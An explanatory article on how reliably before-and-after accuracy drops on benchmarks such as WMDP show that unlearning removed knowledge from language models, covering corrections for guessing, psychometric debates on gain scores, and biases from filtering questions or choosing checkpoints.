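# How reliable are before-and-after difference scores as evidence that AI knowledge was removed?

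## What is a before-and-after score, and what is it used to prove?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has some specified knowledge. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous collections of text. A model trained on much of the public internet picks up home addresses, copyrighted novels and laboratory methods, some of which unlearning is meant to remove. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never encountered the material.

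One reason to remove knowledge from a model is privacy. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, list similar rights in British and Californian law. The surest way to honour such a request is to delete the model, remove the person's data from the training set and retrain. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, a report for the European Data Protection Board, finds that this works well for small models but is very expensive for large ones, and that it requires the developer to still have the training data. Engineers also cannot simply find and delete the relevant part of the model, because each training step builds on all the earlier ones and nobody knows how a given document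 shaped the result.

The other main reason for unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A model that refuses to answer still has the knowledge, and a clever prompt may bring it out. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, therefore want unlearning to make the knowledge irrecoverable even for someone who works hard to extract it. Hazardous knowledge is a less specific target than a privacy request, which concerns particular records. The same dangerous fact may appear in a textbook, a paper and a forum post, so the developer unlearns from a sample of relevant texts and hopes the effect extends to the rest.

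### Forget questions and retain questions

To find out whether the attempt worked, developers usually test the base model (the model before the attempt) and the unlearned model (the model after it) on the same forget questions, which cover the knowledge they want to remove. The mean drop is the base model's accuracy minus the unlearned model's accuracy, averaged over all forget questions.

Both models also answer retain questions, which test knowledge the developer wants to keep. Without these, a model that had been damaged in general could be mistaken for one that had unlearned successfully. When Li and colleagues applied an existing method called LLMU to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the model's accuracy on forget questions about biology fell from 63.7% to 59.5%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic subjects, fell much further, from 58.1% to 44.7%, and its rating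 for conversation fell from 7.33 to 1.00. With such large losses elsewhere, the drop in biology is little evidence that the method removed biology knowledge in particular.

Their own method, RMU, did far better. It trains the model further to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text while keeping its activity on harmless text close to what it was. Zephyr-7B's biology score fell to 31.2%, while its MMLU score fell only to 57.1%. But the MMLU average hid a much larger drop in virology, from 52.4% to roughly the level of blind guessing, even though that section covers introductory material the developers did not want to remove. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) argue that existing benchmarks in general do not check harmless questions close to the removed topic.

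### The WMDP benchmark

The standard forget questions for hazardous knowledge come from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The first release had 4,157. In April 2024 the maintainers removed some cybersecurity questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse, according to their notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms. Zephyr-7B's biology score was 65.5% in the first release's results and 63.7% in the later ones, a drop of almost two points without any unlearning. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to use the same version of the test for both scores.

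The benchmark is a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Experts filtered out questions with sensitive content before publication, so the remaining questions test closely related knowledge. Li and colleagues checked how well the proxy works with 122 biology questions that they had held back as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

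A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Li and colleagues take the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as its answer to a multiple-choice question. This rule always produces an answer, so a model without the relevant knowledge still gets about a quarter of the questions right. The score expected from blind guessing, 25% on four-option questions, is called nominal chance.

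The common test in 2026 is still accuracy on WMDP paired with accuracy on MMLU. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), *UnlearningSoup* (2026) and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) all use it to evaluate unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. The version of WMDP in Inspect Evals, a UK government library of AI tests, also computes simple accuracy.

WMDP comes with a collection of texts to unlearn from, but a developer could remove everything those texts taught a model and still be left with a score well above the 25% usually expected after unlearning. The texts may not cover what many of the questions ask. *SHRED* (2026) searched them for keywords from each correct answer and found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental.

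### How much of a score is knowledge?

Because a model always answers, its score mixes knowledge with luck. A simple model of guessing separates the two. Suppose a language model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. It gets all of the first group right and a quarter of the second, so its expected score *s* is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

Solving for *k* gives

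*k* = (4*s* − 1)/3.

On a 100-question test, a score of 60% then corresponds to knowing about 47 answers and guessing about 13 correctly. A score of 30% corresponds to knowing about 7 and guessing about 23 correctly, so more than three quarters of the correct answers came from guessing.

Other benchmarks use the same correction for guessing. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand the arts, gives the formula for any number of options as (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance). *FactoryBench* (2026), which deals with industrial machines, applies the correction to each question. With four options, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1/3, so random guessing averages zero.

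The table applies the formula to the scores that Li and colleagues report for RMU on three models.

| Model and subject | Before | After | Mean drop (points) | Share known before | Share known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 32.5 | 52% | 8% |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 15.8 | 25% | 4% |
| Yi-34B, biology | 75.3% | 30.7% | 44.6 | 67% | 8% |
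| Yi-34B, cybersecurity | 49.7% | 29.0% | 20.7 | 33% | 5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, biology | 74.8% | 34.0% | 40.8 | 66% | 12% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, cybersecurity | 52.0% | 30.8% | 21.2 | 36% | 8% |

Scores drop about half as much on cybersecurity as on biology, but the models also scored much lower on cybersecurity to begin with.

These shares are approximate. The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing, but real knowledge is often partial. A model that could rule out exactly two wrong options on every question would score 50%. The formula would estimate that it knows a third of the answers, although it can't fully identify any of them. A model without the knowledge may also score above 25% by using clues in the wording of the options.

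Guessing distorts the results on individual questions even more. The question-level drop has three possible values: 1 if the base model was right and the unlearned model wrong, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 if nothing changed. The mean drop is the average of these values. Suppose a base model scores 30% on 1,000 forget questions, and unlearning removes all the relevant knowledge, so the score falls to 25%. About 67 of the base model's answers came from knowledge rather than guessing. The unlearned model has to guess on those questions and gets about 50 of them wrong. Both models guess on the other 933. If their guesses are unrelated, about 175 questions go from right to wrong by chance, and another 175 go from wrong to right. In total, about 225 questions go from right to wrong, but only 50 of them reflect lost knowledge, so a list of the questions the model "forgot" would be mostly noise.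 The chance changes cancel in the average, and the mean drop is still the correct five points.

### True score and error

The cancelling is never perfect on a real test, because the number of questions is limited. Psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, splits an observed score into a true score and an error. For a language model, the true score can be defined as the accuracy it would reach on an endless supply of questions of the same kind. The error is the gap between that accuracy and the model's score on the questions actually used, and it comes mainly from which questions happened to be on the test. Repeating the test will not necessarily show this error, because a model that always picks its most probable answer letter will give the same answers to the same prompts.

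The standard error is the typical size of this gap. For a true score *p* and a test of *n* independent questions, it equals the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Suppose a base model has a true score of 30% and takes a test of 100 questions. The standard error is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7/100, or about 4.6 points. One set of 100 questions might give 27% and another 34%, with no change in the model. About 95% of such tests would land within two standard errors, between 21% and 39%. The model's true score is only five points above the nominal chance level of 25%, so the error on a single test is almost as large as the whole amount that unlearning could remove.

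Longer tests shrink the error, but halving it takes four times as many questions. The same model's standard error on the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP would be 1.3 points. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) gives a 95% margin of about ±1.6 points for a test of 3,842 questions, or a standard error of about 0.8 points.

### Three claims that rest on one drop

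Developers use a drop in the mean score to support three claims: that the score fell, that the model knows less, and that the knowledge is gone. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

The claim that the score fell is about performance on a test. Supporting it requires the same questions and prompts both times, and a drop too large to attribute to chance. RMU's 32.5-point drop on biology easily meets the size requirement, at about 24 times the standard error of either score. LLMU lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score by 4.5 points, which is about four standard errors on 1,987 questions. On a test of 100 questions, the same drop would have been less than one standard error, too small to distinguish from chance.

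Saying that the model knows less is a claim about why its score fell. Retain questions help rule out general damage, but unlearning can also change how a model picks its answers. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) added a fifth option, "I don't know", to multiple-choice forget questions. Models that had undergone gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted material, chose it very often, which looked like a sign of ignorance. When the researchers shuffled the position of that option, the rate fell towards chance. The models had been favouring a position in the list, which can lower a score whether or not the model knows the answer.

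For safety and the right to erasure, the most important claim is that the knowledge is gone, but a low score alone can't prove this because the model may still store what it no longer shows. Gu and colleagues look for a WMDP accuracy near 25% as the sign of effective forgetting, but Li and colleagues write that question-answering accuracy "fails to assess whether knowledge has been fully removed". Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions. After further training on five samples from the retain set, which should have contained none of the removed material, it scored 62.4%, against 64.4% for the base model. Feng and colleagues warn that further training can sometimes teach a model new things, though five samples are very few to teach that much biology. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) finds that existing unlearning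 methods also fail when an engineer compresses the model to four bits per parameter, a common way to make it cheaper to run. New learning can't explain that result, because compression doesn't teach the model any biology.

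## Does the classic case against change scores apply to a model's drop in accuracy?

Schools and psychologists have long measured change by testing people twice and subtracting one score from the other. They call the result a gain score or change score, and a model's drop in accuracy is the same measure with the sign reversed. Specialists in psychometrics argued for decades about whether such scores are any good, and their best-known conclusion was that researchers should rarely use them. That conclusion holds for the drop on a single forget question, but it mostly doesn't apply to the mean drop.

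### The case against gain scores

Much of the early case against change scores came from Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service. In *The Measurement of Growth* (1956), he used a numerical example to show how poorly subtracting the first score from the second can estimate a student's gain, and derived a formula that estimates the true gain from both scores. In *Elementary Models for Measuring Change* (1962), he attributed much of the confusion about measuring change to measurement error and to regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score less extremely the next time.

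Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, warned generally against raw gains, mainly because they are "systematically related to any random error of measurement". A measured gain is the change in the true score plus the error on the second test minus the error on the first. Suppose two pupils both improve from a true score of 50 to 60. On the first test, one is lucky and gets 55, while the other is unlucky and gets 45. If both get 60 on the second test, their measured gains are 5 and 15 points, although they learned the same amount. For a model, we measure a drop instead of a gain, so a lucky guess by the base model makes the drop on that question look larger.

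Cronbach and Furby then go through four purposes for which researchers compute gains. The first is to compare treatments, for which they would compare final scores, adjusting for where people started. The second is to learn what kinds of people learn fastest, which researchers can do without subtraction by relating final scores to starting scores and people's other attributes. The third is to pick out pupils for special help. For this they allow a refined gain score, the difference between a pupil's estimated final level and the level predicted from everything known at the start, but they add that luck is very hard to rule out as the explanation for a surprising gain. The fourth is to define a theoretical concept as a difference, such as self-satisfaction as the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of their ideal selves. They object that plain subtraction gives both ratings equal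 weight without any evidence that equal weights are right.

### The reliability of a difference

The technical core of the case is a formula for reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences rather than error. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the variances of the two tests (the squares of their standard deviations) and *r*₁ and *r*₂ their reliabilities. Let *C* be their covariance, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If the errors on the two tests are unrelated, the reliability of the difference is

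(*r*₁*v*₁ + *r*₂*v*₂ − 2*C*) / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ − 2*C*).

The top line is the variance of the true changes and the bottom line is the variance of the observed changes. If both tests have the same variance and the same reliability *r*, and their correlation is *c*, the formula shrinks to

(*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

If two tests each have a respectable reliability of 0.8 and their correlation is 0.7, the reliability of the difference is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. If each test has a variance of 100, 80 of it is true variance and 20 is error. The tests have a covariance of 70, because pupils who do well the first time tend to do well the second time. Subtracting one score from the other removes this shared variance and leaves 10 units of true variance from each test, or 20 in total. The errors are uncorrelated, so all 40 units of error remain. The gains therefore have a variance of 60, of which only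 a third is true variance.

### Strong tests from unreliable differences

Many researchers concluded from such numbers that they should avoid difference scores. Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, replied that the loss of reliability doesn't matter when comparing treatments. They pointed out that the power of a significance test, its probability of detecting a real effect, is greatest when the reliability of the differences is zero.

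Individual gains can have zero reliability even when the average gain is clearly above zero. Suppose 100 pupils take a course that raises every pupil's true score by exactly 5 points, and measurement error gives the observed gains a standard deviation of 10 points. The true gains don't vary, so the reliability of the gains is zero, and ranking the pupils by gain would rank them by measurement error. But the average gain of 100 pupils has a standard error of 1 point, so the 5-point improvement is five standard errors above zero.

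If the true gains also vary, with the same average of 5 points and a standard deviation of 10, half of the variance in the observed gains is real and their reliability rises to 0.5. But the test of the average gain becomes weaker, because the extra variation raises the standard error to about 1.4 points, which puts the same average only about 3.5 standard errors above zero.

Zimmerman, Williams and Zumbo (1993), in *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences*, confirm the paradox with power calculations. Zimmerman and Zumbo (2015), in *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power*, trace it to how reliability and power are defined. Reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to error variance, while power depends on their sum. They construct two small sets of scores with the same total variance but reliabilities of 0.096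 and 0.904, and a significance test has the same power on both.

Measurement error still matters. Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions*, insisted that a powerful test of differences requires reliable measurement. Overall (1989), in *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve*, agreed that the reliability of the original tests matters, and explained that zero reliability was a deliberately extreme example to counter the belief that nobody should use difference scores. The two positions are compatible because less error always makes an average change easier to detect, and so does less variation in the true changes, even though less variation lowers reliability.

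Other defenders denied that difference scores are usually so unreliable. In a short 1983 paper, Rogosa and Willett argued against the claim that they always are, which Willett's summary in the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change* calls the "standard myth". Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, point out that the short formula assumes equal variances, which is the least favourable case. An effective treatment often changes how widely people's scores spread. In one of their examples, the first test has a reliability of 0.5, the second has a reliability of 0.9 and ten times the first's standard deviation, and the true scores correlate at 0.5. The difference then has a reliability of 0.89. They add that many gain scores are still unreliable in practice.

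A further reply that year, *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, concedes that reliability isn't the same as precision even for a single test. If six people all have a true score of 100 and the errors are tiny, every score is almost exactly right. The reliability is still zero, because reliability describes how well scores distinguish between people, and these six don't differ.

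### Questions in the place of persons

When this debate is applied to unlearning, forget questions take the place of the people tested in psychometrics. The base model's result on a question is the first score, and the unlearned model's result is the second. A model's true score on a question is the share of attempts it would get right if it answered many times, with any guesses made independently. With four options, the true score is 1 if the model knows the answer and 0.25 if it guesses blindly.

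A developer who reports a mean drop is describing the effect of a treatment on one group. Cronbach and Furby discuss this design, in which a single group takes a test before and after treatment and there is no comparison group. They see no use for estimates of each person's true gain here, because these would average to the observed mean gain. They call the difference between the two sample means "the best available estimate" of the mean true change. The most famous critics of change scores therefore accept the mean drop as a measure of how far the score fell.

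That endorsement assumes that errors are as likely to be positive as negative. If a developer keeps only the questions that the base model got right, the errors in the first score are mostly lucky guesses, so they no longer cancel.

One of Cronbach and Furby's other warnings does apply to the mean drop. The same test can draw on different mental processes at different times. For example, beginners at a motor task rely on understanding the instructions, but practised people don't. Cronbach and Furby therefore caution researchers against assuming that a change in score is a change in one particular ability. An unlearned model may have begun to favour one answer position, as in Gu and colleagues' experiment, and subtracting one score from the other can't distinguish that from lost knowledge.

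### How reliable is the drop on one question?

Question-level drops are different because their errors don't average out across questions. Their reliability is easy to work out in a simple case where the base model knows some answers and guesses blindly on the rest, unlearning removes all the relevant knowledge, and the unlearned model makes fresh guesses on every question.

On a question the base model knew, the true score falls from 1 to 0.25, a true drop of 0.75. On every other question, the true drop is zero. If the base model knew a share *k* of the answers, the variance of the true drops is *k*(1 − *k*) × 0.75², which equals (*s* − 0.25)(1 − *s*), where *s* is the base model's score.

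The observed drop is the difference between two right-or-wrong results. Because the unlearned model guesses afresh on every question, its results are unrelated to the base model's, and the variances simply add. The base model's results have a variance of *s*(1 − *s*), and the unlearned model's have a variance of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. The reliability of the question-level drops is therefore

(*s* − 0.25)(1 − *s*) / (*s*(1 − *s*) + 0.1875).

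The reliability is 0.035/0.3975, or about 0.09, for a base model that scores 30%, and 0.14/0.4275, or about 0.33, for one that scores 60%. The table adds other starting scores and compares the reliability with the strength of the evidence from the mean drop on 1,000 questions.

| Base model's score | Share known | Reliability of question-level drops | Mean drop (points) | Mean drop in standard errors |
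|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 0.09 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.21 | 15 | 7.3 |
| 60% | 47% | 0.33 | 35 | 16.9 |
| 80% | 73% | 0.32 | 55 | 29.5 |
| 95% | 93% | 0.15 | 70 | 45.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 75 | 54.8 |

The reliability never rises above about 0.34, and it falls again when the base model knows nearly everything. The bottom row is a pure case of Overall and Woodward's paradox. The model has lost every answer, so the true drop is the same on all questions, and the evidence for an average loss is overwhelming. The unlearned model still gets about 250 of the 1,000 questions right, but which ones it gets right is a matter of luck.

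Williams and Zimmerman defended difference scores by showing that they can be almost as reliable as the two tests they compare. This doesn't make a question-level drop reliable, because each of its two tests is a single question. When the base model scores 30%, its result on one question has a reliability of only about 0.17. The unlearned model's result has a reliability of zero, because its true score is 0.25 on every question.

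The assumption of fresh guesses matters a great deal, because a lightly altered model might repeat the base model's guess wherever the base model was guessing. Cronbach and Furby call scores "linked" when the same circumstances influence both, and Williams and Zimmerman note that errors shared by both tests make differences more reliable. If the unlearned model repeated all of the base model's guesses, the reliability would be about 0.74 for a base model that scores 30% and about 0.62 for one that scores 60%.

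Developers can check which case they are closer to by counting the questions that go from wrong to right. If the base model scores 30% and removal is complete, about 175 questions in 1,000 would do so with fresh guessing, and none would with repeated guesses.

### Lists of forgotten facts

Some researchers still have good reasons to look at single questions. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) study what models forget when developers train them further for other purposes, in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They argue that forgetting one fact does not "average out" when a model recalls another, and that a stable average can hide large losses. They count each question that goes from right to wrong as forgotten, and each that goes from wrong to right as a gain.

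They also subtract the number of false cases of forgetting that they expect from lucky guesses. They estimate this by multiplying the share of questions that the first model guessed correctly by the share that the second model got wrong. In the earlier example of a model that falls from 30% to 25%, this gives 17.5% of all questions. Subtracting it from the 22.5% that went from right to wrong leaves 5%, which is the correct answer. But the correction works only on the total, so it can't show which 50 of the 225 questions on the list were real losses.

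Even the total can be wrong when the second model still has knowledge. Suppose a model scores 60% twice, knows the same answers both times and makes fresh guesses on the other questions. About 10% of the questions go from right to wrong by chance. The correction subtracts only 5.3%, because it uses the second model's error rate on all questions (40%) instead of its error rate on guessed questions (75%). The corrected estimate of forgetting would be almost 5% of the questions, when the correct figure is zero.

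*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) measures forgetting as the share of initially correct answers that a model later gets wrong, without adjusting for chance. This omission matters little when answers are hard to guess. But on four-option questions with fresh guesses on each test, a model that scored 30% both times with no change in its knowledge would appear to have forgotten 58% of what it first got right. If it scored 60% both times, it would appear to have forgotten 17%.

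A list of facts that survived unlearning is just as unreliable. If a base model scores 60% on 1,000 questions and unlearning removes everything, the unlearned model will still get about 150 of the original 600 right by guessing, and those 150 would look like facts that resist removal.

Repeating the unlearning offers some protection against lucky guesses. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for samples that are easy or hard to unlearn. It repeats each unlearning method five times with different random seeds and keeps only the samples that come out the same way in every run. On four-option questions, independent guesses would be right in all five runs only about once in a thousand. The protection would be weaker if all five models favoured the same answer letter.

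Cheng and colleagues work with free text about invented authors, and judge each sample by how low a probability the model assigns to the text after unlearning. They use the clearest cases to predict how hard other samples will be to unlearn, based on the base model's internal pathways. When they built whole forget sets from samples they predicted would be hard, unlearning was on average 14.1 points less effective than with the standard set. It was 3.3 points more effective with samples they predicted would be easy. Since these are averages over many samples, they are good evidence that some facts are harder to remove than others.

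### Which kinds of facts are easiest to remove?

To explain such differences, researchers may correlate question-level drops with some property of the facts, such as how often each one appears in the training data. Error biases these correlations towards zero. If the property is measured without error, the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability of the drops. Under complete removal and fresh guessing, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.15 when the base model scores 30%, and as about 0.29 when it scores 60%.

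Small samples make the weakened correlation even harder to detect. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports results on 112 biology questions and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. With 112 questions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.19 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a researcher would miss a correlation of 0.15 more often than not.

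A strong correlation with the drop in accuracy could also reflect what the base model knew before unlearning. If unlearning removes all the targeted knowledge, the true drop is large for questions the base model could answer and zero for the rest. Common facts would then show larger drops than rare ones if the base model knew them better, even though both had been completely removed. Lord gave a similar warning about studies of weight gain, and advised researchers to hold initial weight constant when looking for the causes of the gain. The problem also arises when researchers measure probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects a measure of absolute change because it may unfairly penalise samples that had a low probability from the start.

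Lord also recommended repeating measurements so that the errors average out. For a model, this means asking about each fact several times, changing the wording or the order of options so that the model has to guess anew. If the knowledge was completely removed, a researcher would need about 8 versions of each question to raise the reliability of question-level drops to 0.8 when the base model scores 60%, and about 41 when it scores 30%.

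Comparing the averages of large groups is usually more practical. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, some shown ten times as often as others. After training, the models answered questions about both groups about equally well, so neither group had more accuracy to lose. The researchers then made the models unlearn one group or the other. In the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% whichever group was unlearned. But when asked to complete the biographies instead, the model kept about 20 points more accuracy on the frequent group than on the rare one.

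*RippleBench* (2025) also compares averages, grouping questions by how distant their topics are from the unlearned material. The base model scores consistently well at every distance. After unlearning, accuracy is much lower on topics close to that material and, for nearly all methods, recovers on more distant ones. Accuracy also fluctuates at the same distances for all the methods, which *RippleBench* attributes to the questions rather than to unlearning.

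Group averages are much less useful when the base model knew little. Suppose it scores 30% on 500 common facts and 30% on 500 rare ones, and unlearning removes everything it knew about the rare facts and nothing about the common ones. The two mean drops should differ by five points. If the model guesses afresh on each test, the standard error of that difference is about four points, so even this difference, the largest possible, could easily be due to chance.

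## Can knowledge seem to vanish because of how the questions were chosen?

If a developer uses the base model's answers to decide which forget questions to count, lucky and unlucky guesses no longer cancel out in the mean drop. The chosen questions will include some lucky guesses, and most of that luck won't repeat, so the score will fall on the second test even if the model has lost no knowledge.

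This is an example of regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains that it happens whenever two paired measurements are not perfectly correlated, such as midterm and final marks. Students with extremely high midterm marks tend to get less extreme marks in the final because many of them were lucky the first time, not because they became less able. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that researchers can easily mistake regression to the mean for the effect of a health programme if they have no comparable group that went without the programme. According to *Regression toward the mean*, evaluators of medical rehabilitation who overlook the effect tend to credit the treatment with a patient's whole recovery.

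### Keeping only the questions the model got right

Developers have good reason to filter their forget questions, because nobody can remove knowledge a model never had, and questions it can't answer only add noise. The simplest filter is to test the base model once and keep the questions it gets right.

Suppose a base model scores 40% on 100 four-option questions. The formula for guessing implies that it knows 20 answers and guesses on the other 80, getting 20 of those right. The filter keeps the 40 questions the model answered correctly, half of them by lucky guesses. The base model scores 100% on these 40 simply because of how the developer chose them.

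Suppose the developer applies a method that removes no knowledge but disturbs the model enough that it makes new guesses on the questions it doesn't know. The model still gets the 20 known answers right, but only about 5 of the 20 it had guessed correctly before. Its score falls by 37.5 points, to 25 out of 40 (62.5%), even though it has lost no knowledge. On all 100 questions, the score would have stayed at about 40%, because about 15 new lucky guesses among the discarded questions would have made up for the 15 lost.

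The false drop is larger for weaker models. If the base model's score is *s*, a share (1 − *s*)/(3*s*) of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Fresh guessing loses three quarters of those, so the false drop is

(1 − *s*)/(4*s*).

The apparent drop is about 6 points for a base model that scores 80% and 25 points for one that scores 50%. A model that knows nothing and scores 25% would appear to fall from 100% to 25%, which would look like perfect unlearning.

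### Why running the test twice doesn't reveal the problem

Giving the unchanged base model the same test again can't separate lucky guesses from knowledge if the model always picks its most probable answer letter. It will repeat its answers and score 100% on the filtered questions however often the developer runs the test. Retesting would work with people because they would make different guesses the second time.

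These frozen guesses can change when the developer alters the model's weights (its internal parameters), the prompt or the order of the options. A guessing model often gives its top two options similar probabilities, so a slight disturbance can swap them. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in Llama 2 and Yi chat models that were compressed by storing their weights less precisely. Accuracy mostly changed by two points or less, but often more than 5% of answers switched between right and wrong, in roughly equal numbers each way. The models' wrong answers changed more often than their right ones, and their top two choices were closer in probability on the questions they got wrong. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes a similar finding, that compression reduces a model's confidence most where it was already unsure.

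Dutta and colleagues found in the same data that five models changed between 3.4% and 12.8% of their originally correct MMLU answers after four-bit compression by three methods. If the researchers had filtered the test to keep only the questions each model originally got right, scores would have dropped by 3.4 to 12.8 points, mostly because of the filter.

However, compression leaves most guesses unchanged. It changed between 9.5% and 23.9% of the models' wrong answers, whereas fresh guessing would change about 75%. The example's false drop of 37.5 points therefore applies when the model makes every guess afresh. Unlearning usually changes a model's answers to forget questions much more than compression does, so its false drops are probably closer to 37.5 points.

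*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressing small models, measures how many of the original model's answers change when it is rerun with different batch sizes and row orders. This helps detect small errors in the computation, but a developer who used it to check a filter would still miss most lucky guesses, because the weights, prompts and option orders stay the same.

### How unlearning studies filter their questions

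Some unlearning studies choose their questions using stricter filters than a single test. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to suppress biology knowledge in two small Gemma models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret, and set biology-related features to negative values whenever those features became active.

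One of the models, gemma-2b-it, answered 560 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions correctly, or 44%. By the guessing formula, about 238 of those were lucky guesses, so keeping only the questions it got right on that one test could have produced a false drop of up to 32 points. Farrell and colleagues instead asked each question with its options in all 24 possible orders, and kept only the 172 questions that the model always got right. Independent guesses would almost never pass this filter. A model that always chose the same letter would also fail, because it would be right in only 6 of the 24 orders. But a model that always chose the longest option could pass without knowing the answer.

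The strict filter removes most lucky guesses, but the result then covers fewer questions. The 172 questions are only 13.5% of the benchmark, and about half of the 322 or so answers that the formula suggests the model knew. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, therefore warns against pooling such results with accuracy on the full benchmark. It reports that 522 questions passed the filter for the other model, gemma-2-2b-it. A result of 50% would mean 86 correct answers for one model and 261 for the other, on different sets of questions.

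Other studies filter in different ways:

- Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, keep facts from a collection called CounterFact if the model gives the right answer a probability above 50%. Lucky guesses are much less likely here than on four-option questions, but a fact that barely passes with one wording might fail with another.
- *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) has the model generate questions and answers, and then asks it five times whether each answer is correct, shuffling the positions of "Yes" and "No". An answer has to get "Yes" every time. Random replies would pass about once in 32 attempts, but a model inclined to agree would pass far more often.
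- *Confess What You Know* (2026) drops question-and-answer pairs if the model doesn't reliably reproduce the answer, which reduces one forget set from 757 pairs to 300.
- Sondej and Yang drop only the questions on which Llama-3.1-8B did worse than random guessing. This reduced their biology questions from 189 to 144 and their cybersecurity questions from 298 to 203. The filter is mild but lopsided, since it discards unlucky results and keeps lucky ones.

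### What happens when weakly held facts are left out?

A filter based on confidence can also exclude real knowledge that the model holds only weakly. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found that excluding such knowledge can make unlearning look more effective than it is. The paper studied facts that a model could infer from other facts. For example, a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano might infer it from the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

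The researchers chose 200 facts that each of their two models affirmed with confidence and applied several unlearning methods. They then looked for related facts that the models still affirmed and had another AI model rate from 0 to 5 how well someone could infer the target fact from them. They measured effectiveness as the average proportional fall in this rating after unlearning.

Wei and colleagues decided which facts to count by asking the model whether each one was true, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". A fact counted if the model chose "Yes" and its uncertainty was below a limit. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one option. Their main limit was 1, which admits some facts that the model gives only a 50% probability of being true. When they lowered the limit to count only facts the model was more confident about,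 unlearning appeared more effective. They conclude that evaluations that leave out weakly held facts can substantially overestimate how well unlearning worked.

One of the paper's examples shows how much the result can depend on where such a limit is set. After unlearning, the entropy for the fact that Robyn Miller worked at the games company Cyan Worlds rose from 0.386 to 1.201, so it no longer counted as known. But the entropy for a related statement, that Miller edited Cyan Worlds, rose only from 0.582 to 0.626. With a limit of 1, this statement still counts as evidence from which someone could infer the forgotten fact. With a limit of 0.6, it would count before unlearning but not after, so a tiny change in confidence would look like the loss of a fact. With a limit of 0.5, it would not count before or after.

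### Reporting the lowest of many scores

Developers can also let chance affect the result when they choose which version of the unlearned model to report. An unlearning run usually produces several saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. If the developer tests them all on the forget questions and reports the lowest score, that score is probably low partly by chance and partly because the checkpoint forgot more.

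Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true score of 28%, and the developer tests them on 408 questions, the size of WMDP's chemistry section. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors below the true score, or near 24%. That is below the nominal chance level of 25%, so a developer who picked that checkpoint could report that no knowledge was left, even though its true score was three points above chance.

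In practice, checkpoints from the same run answer the same questions in similar ways, so their errors are correlated and the lowest score is less extreme. With a correlation of 0.75, the expected lowest score would be about 26%.

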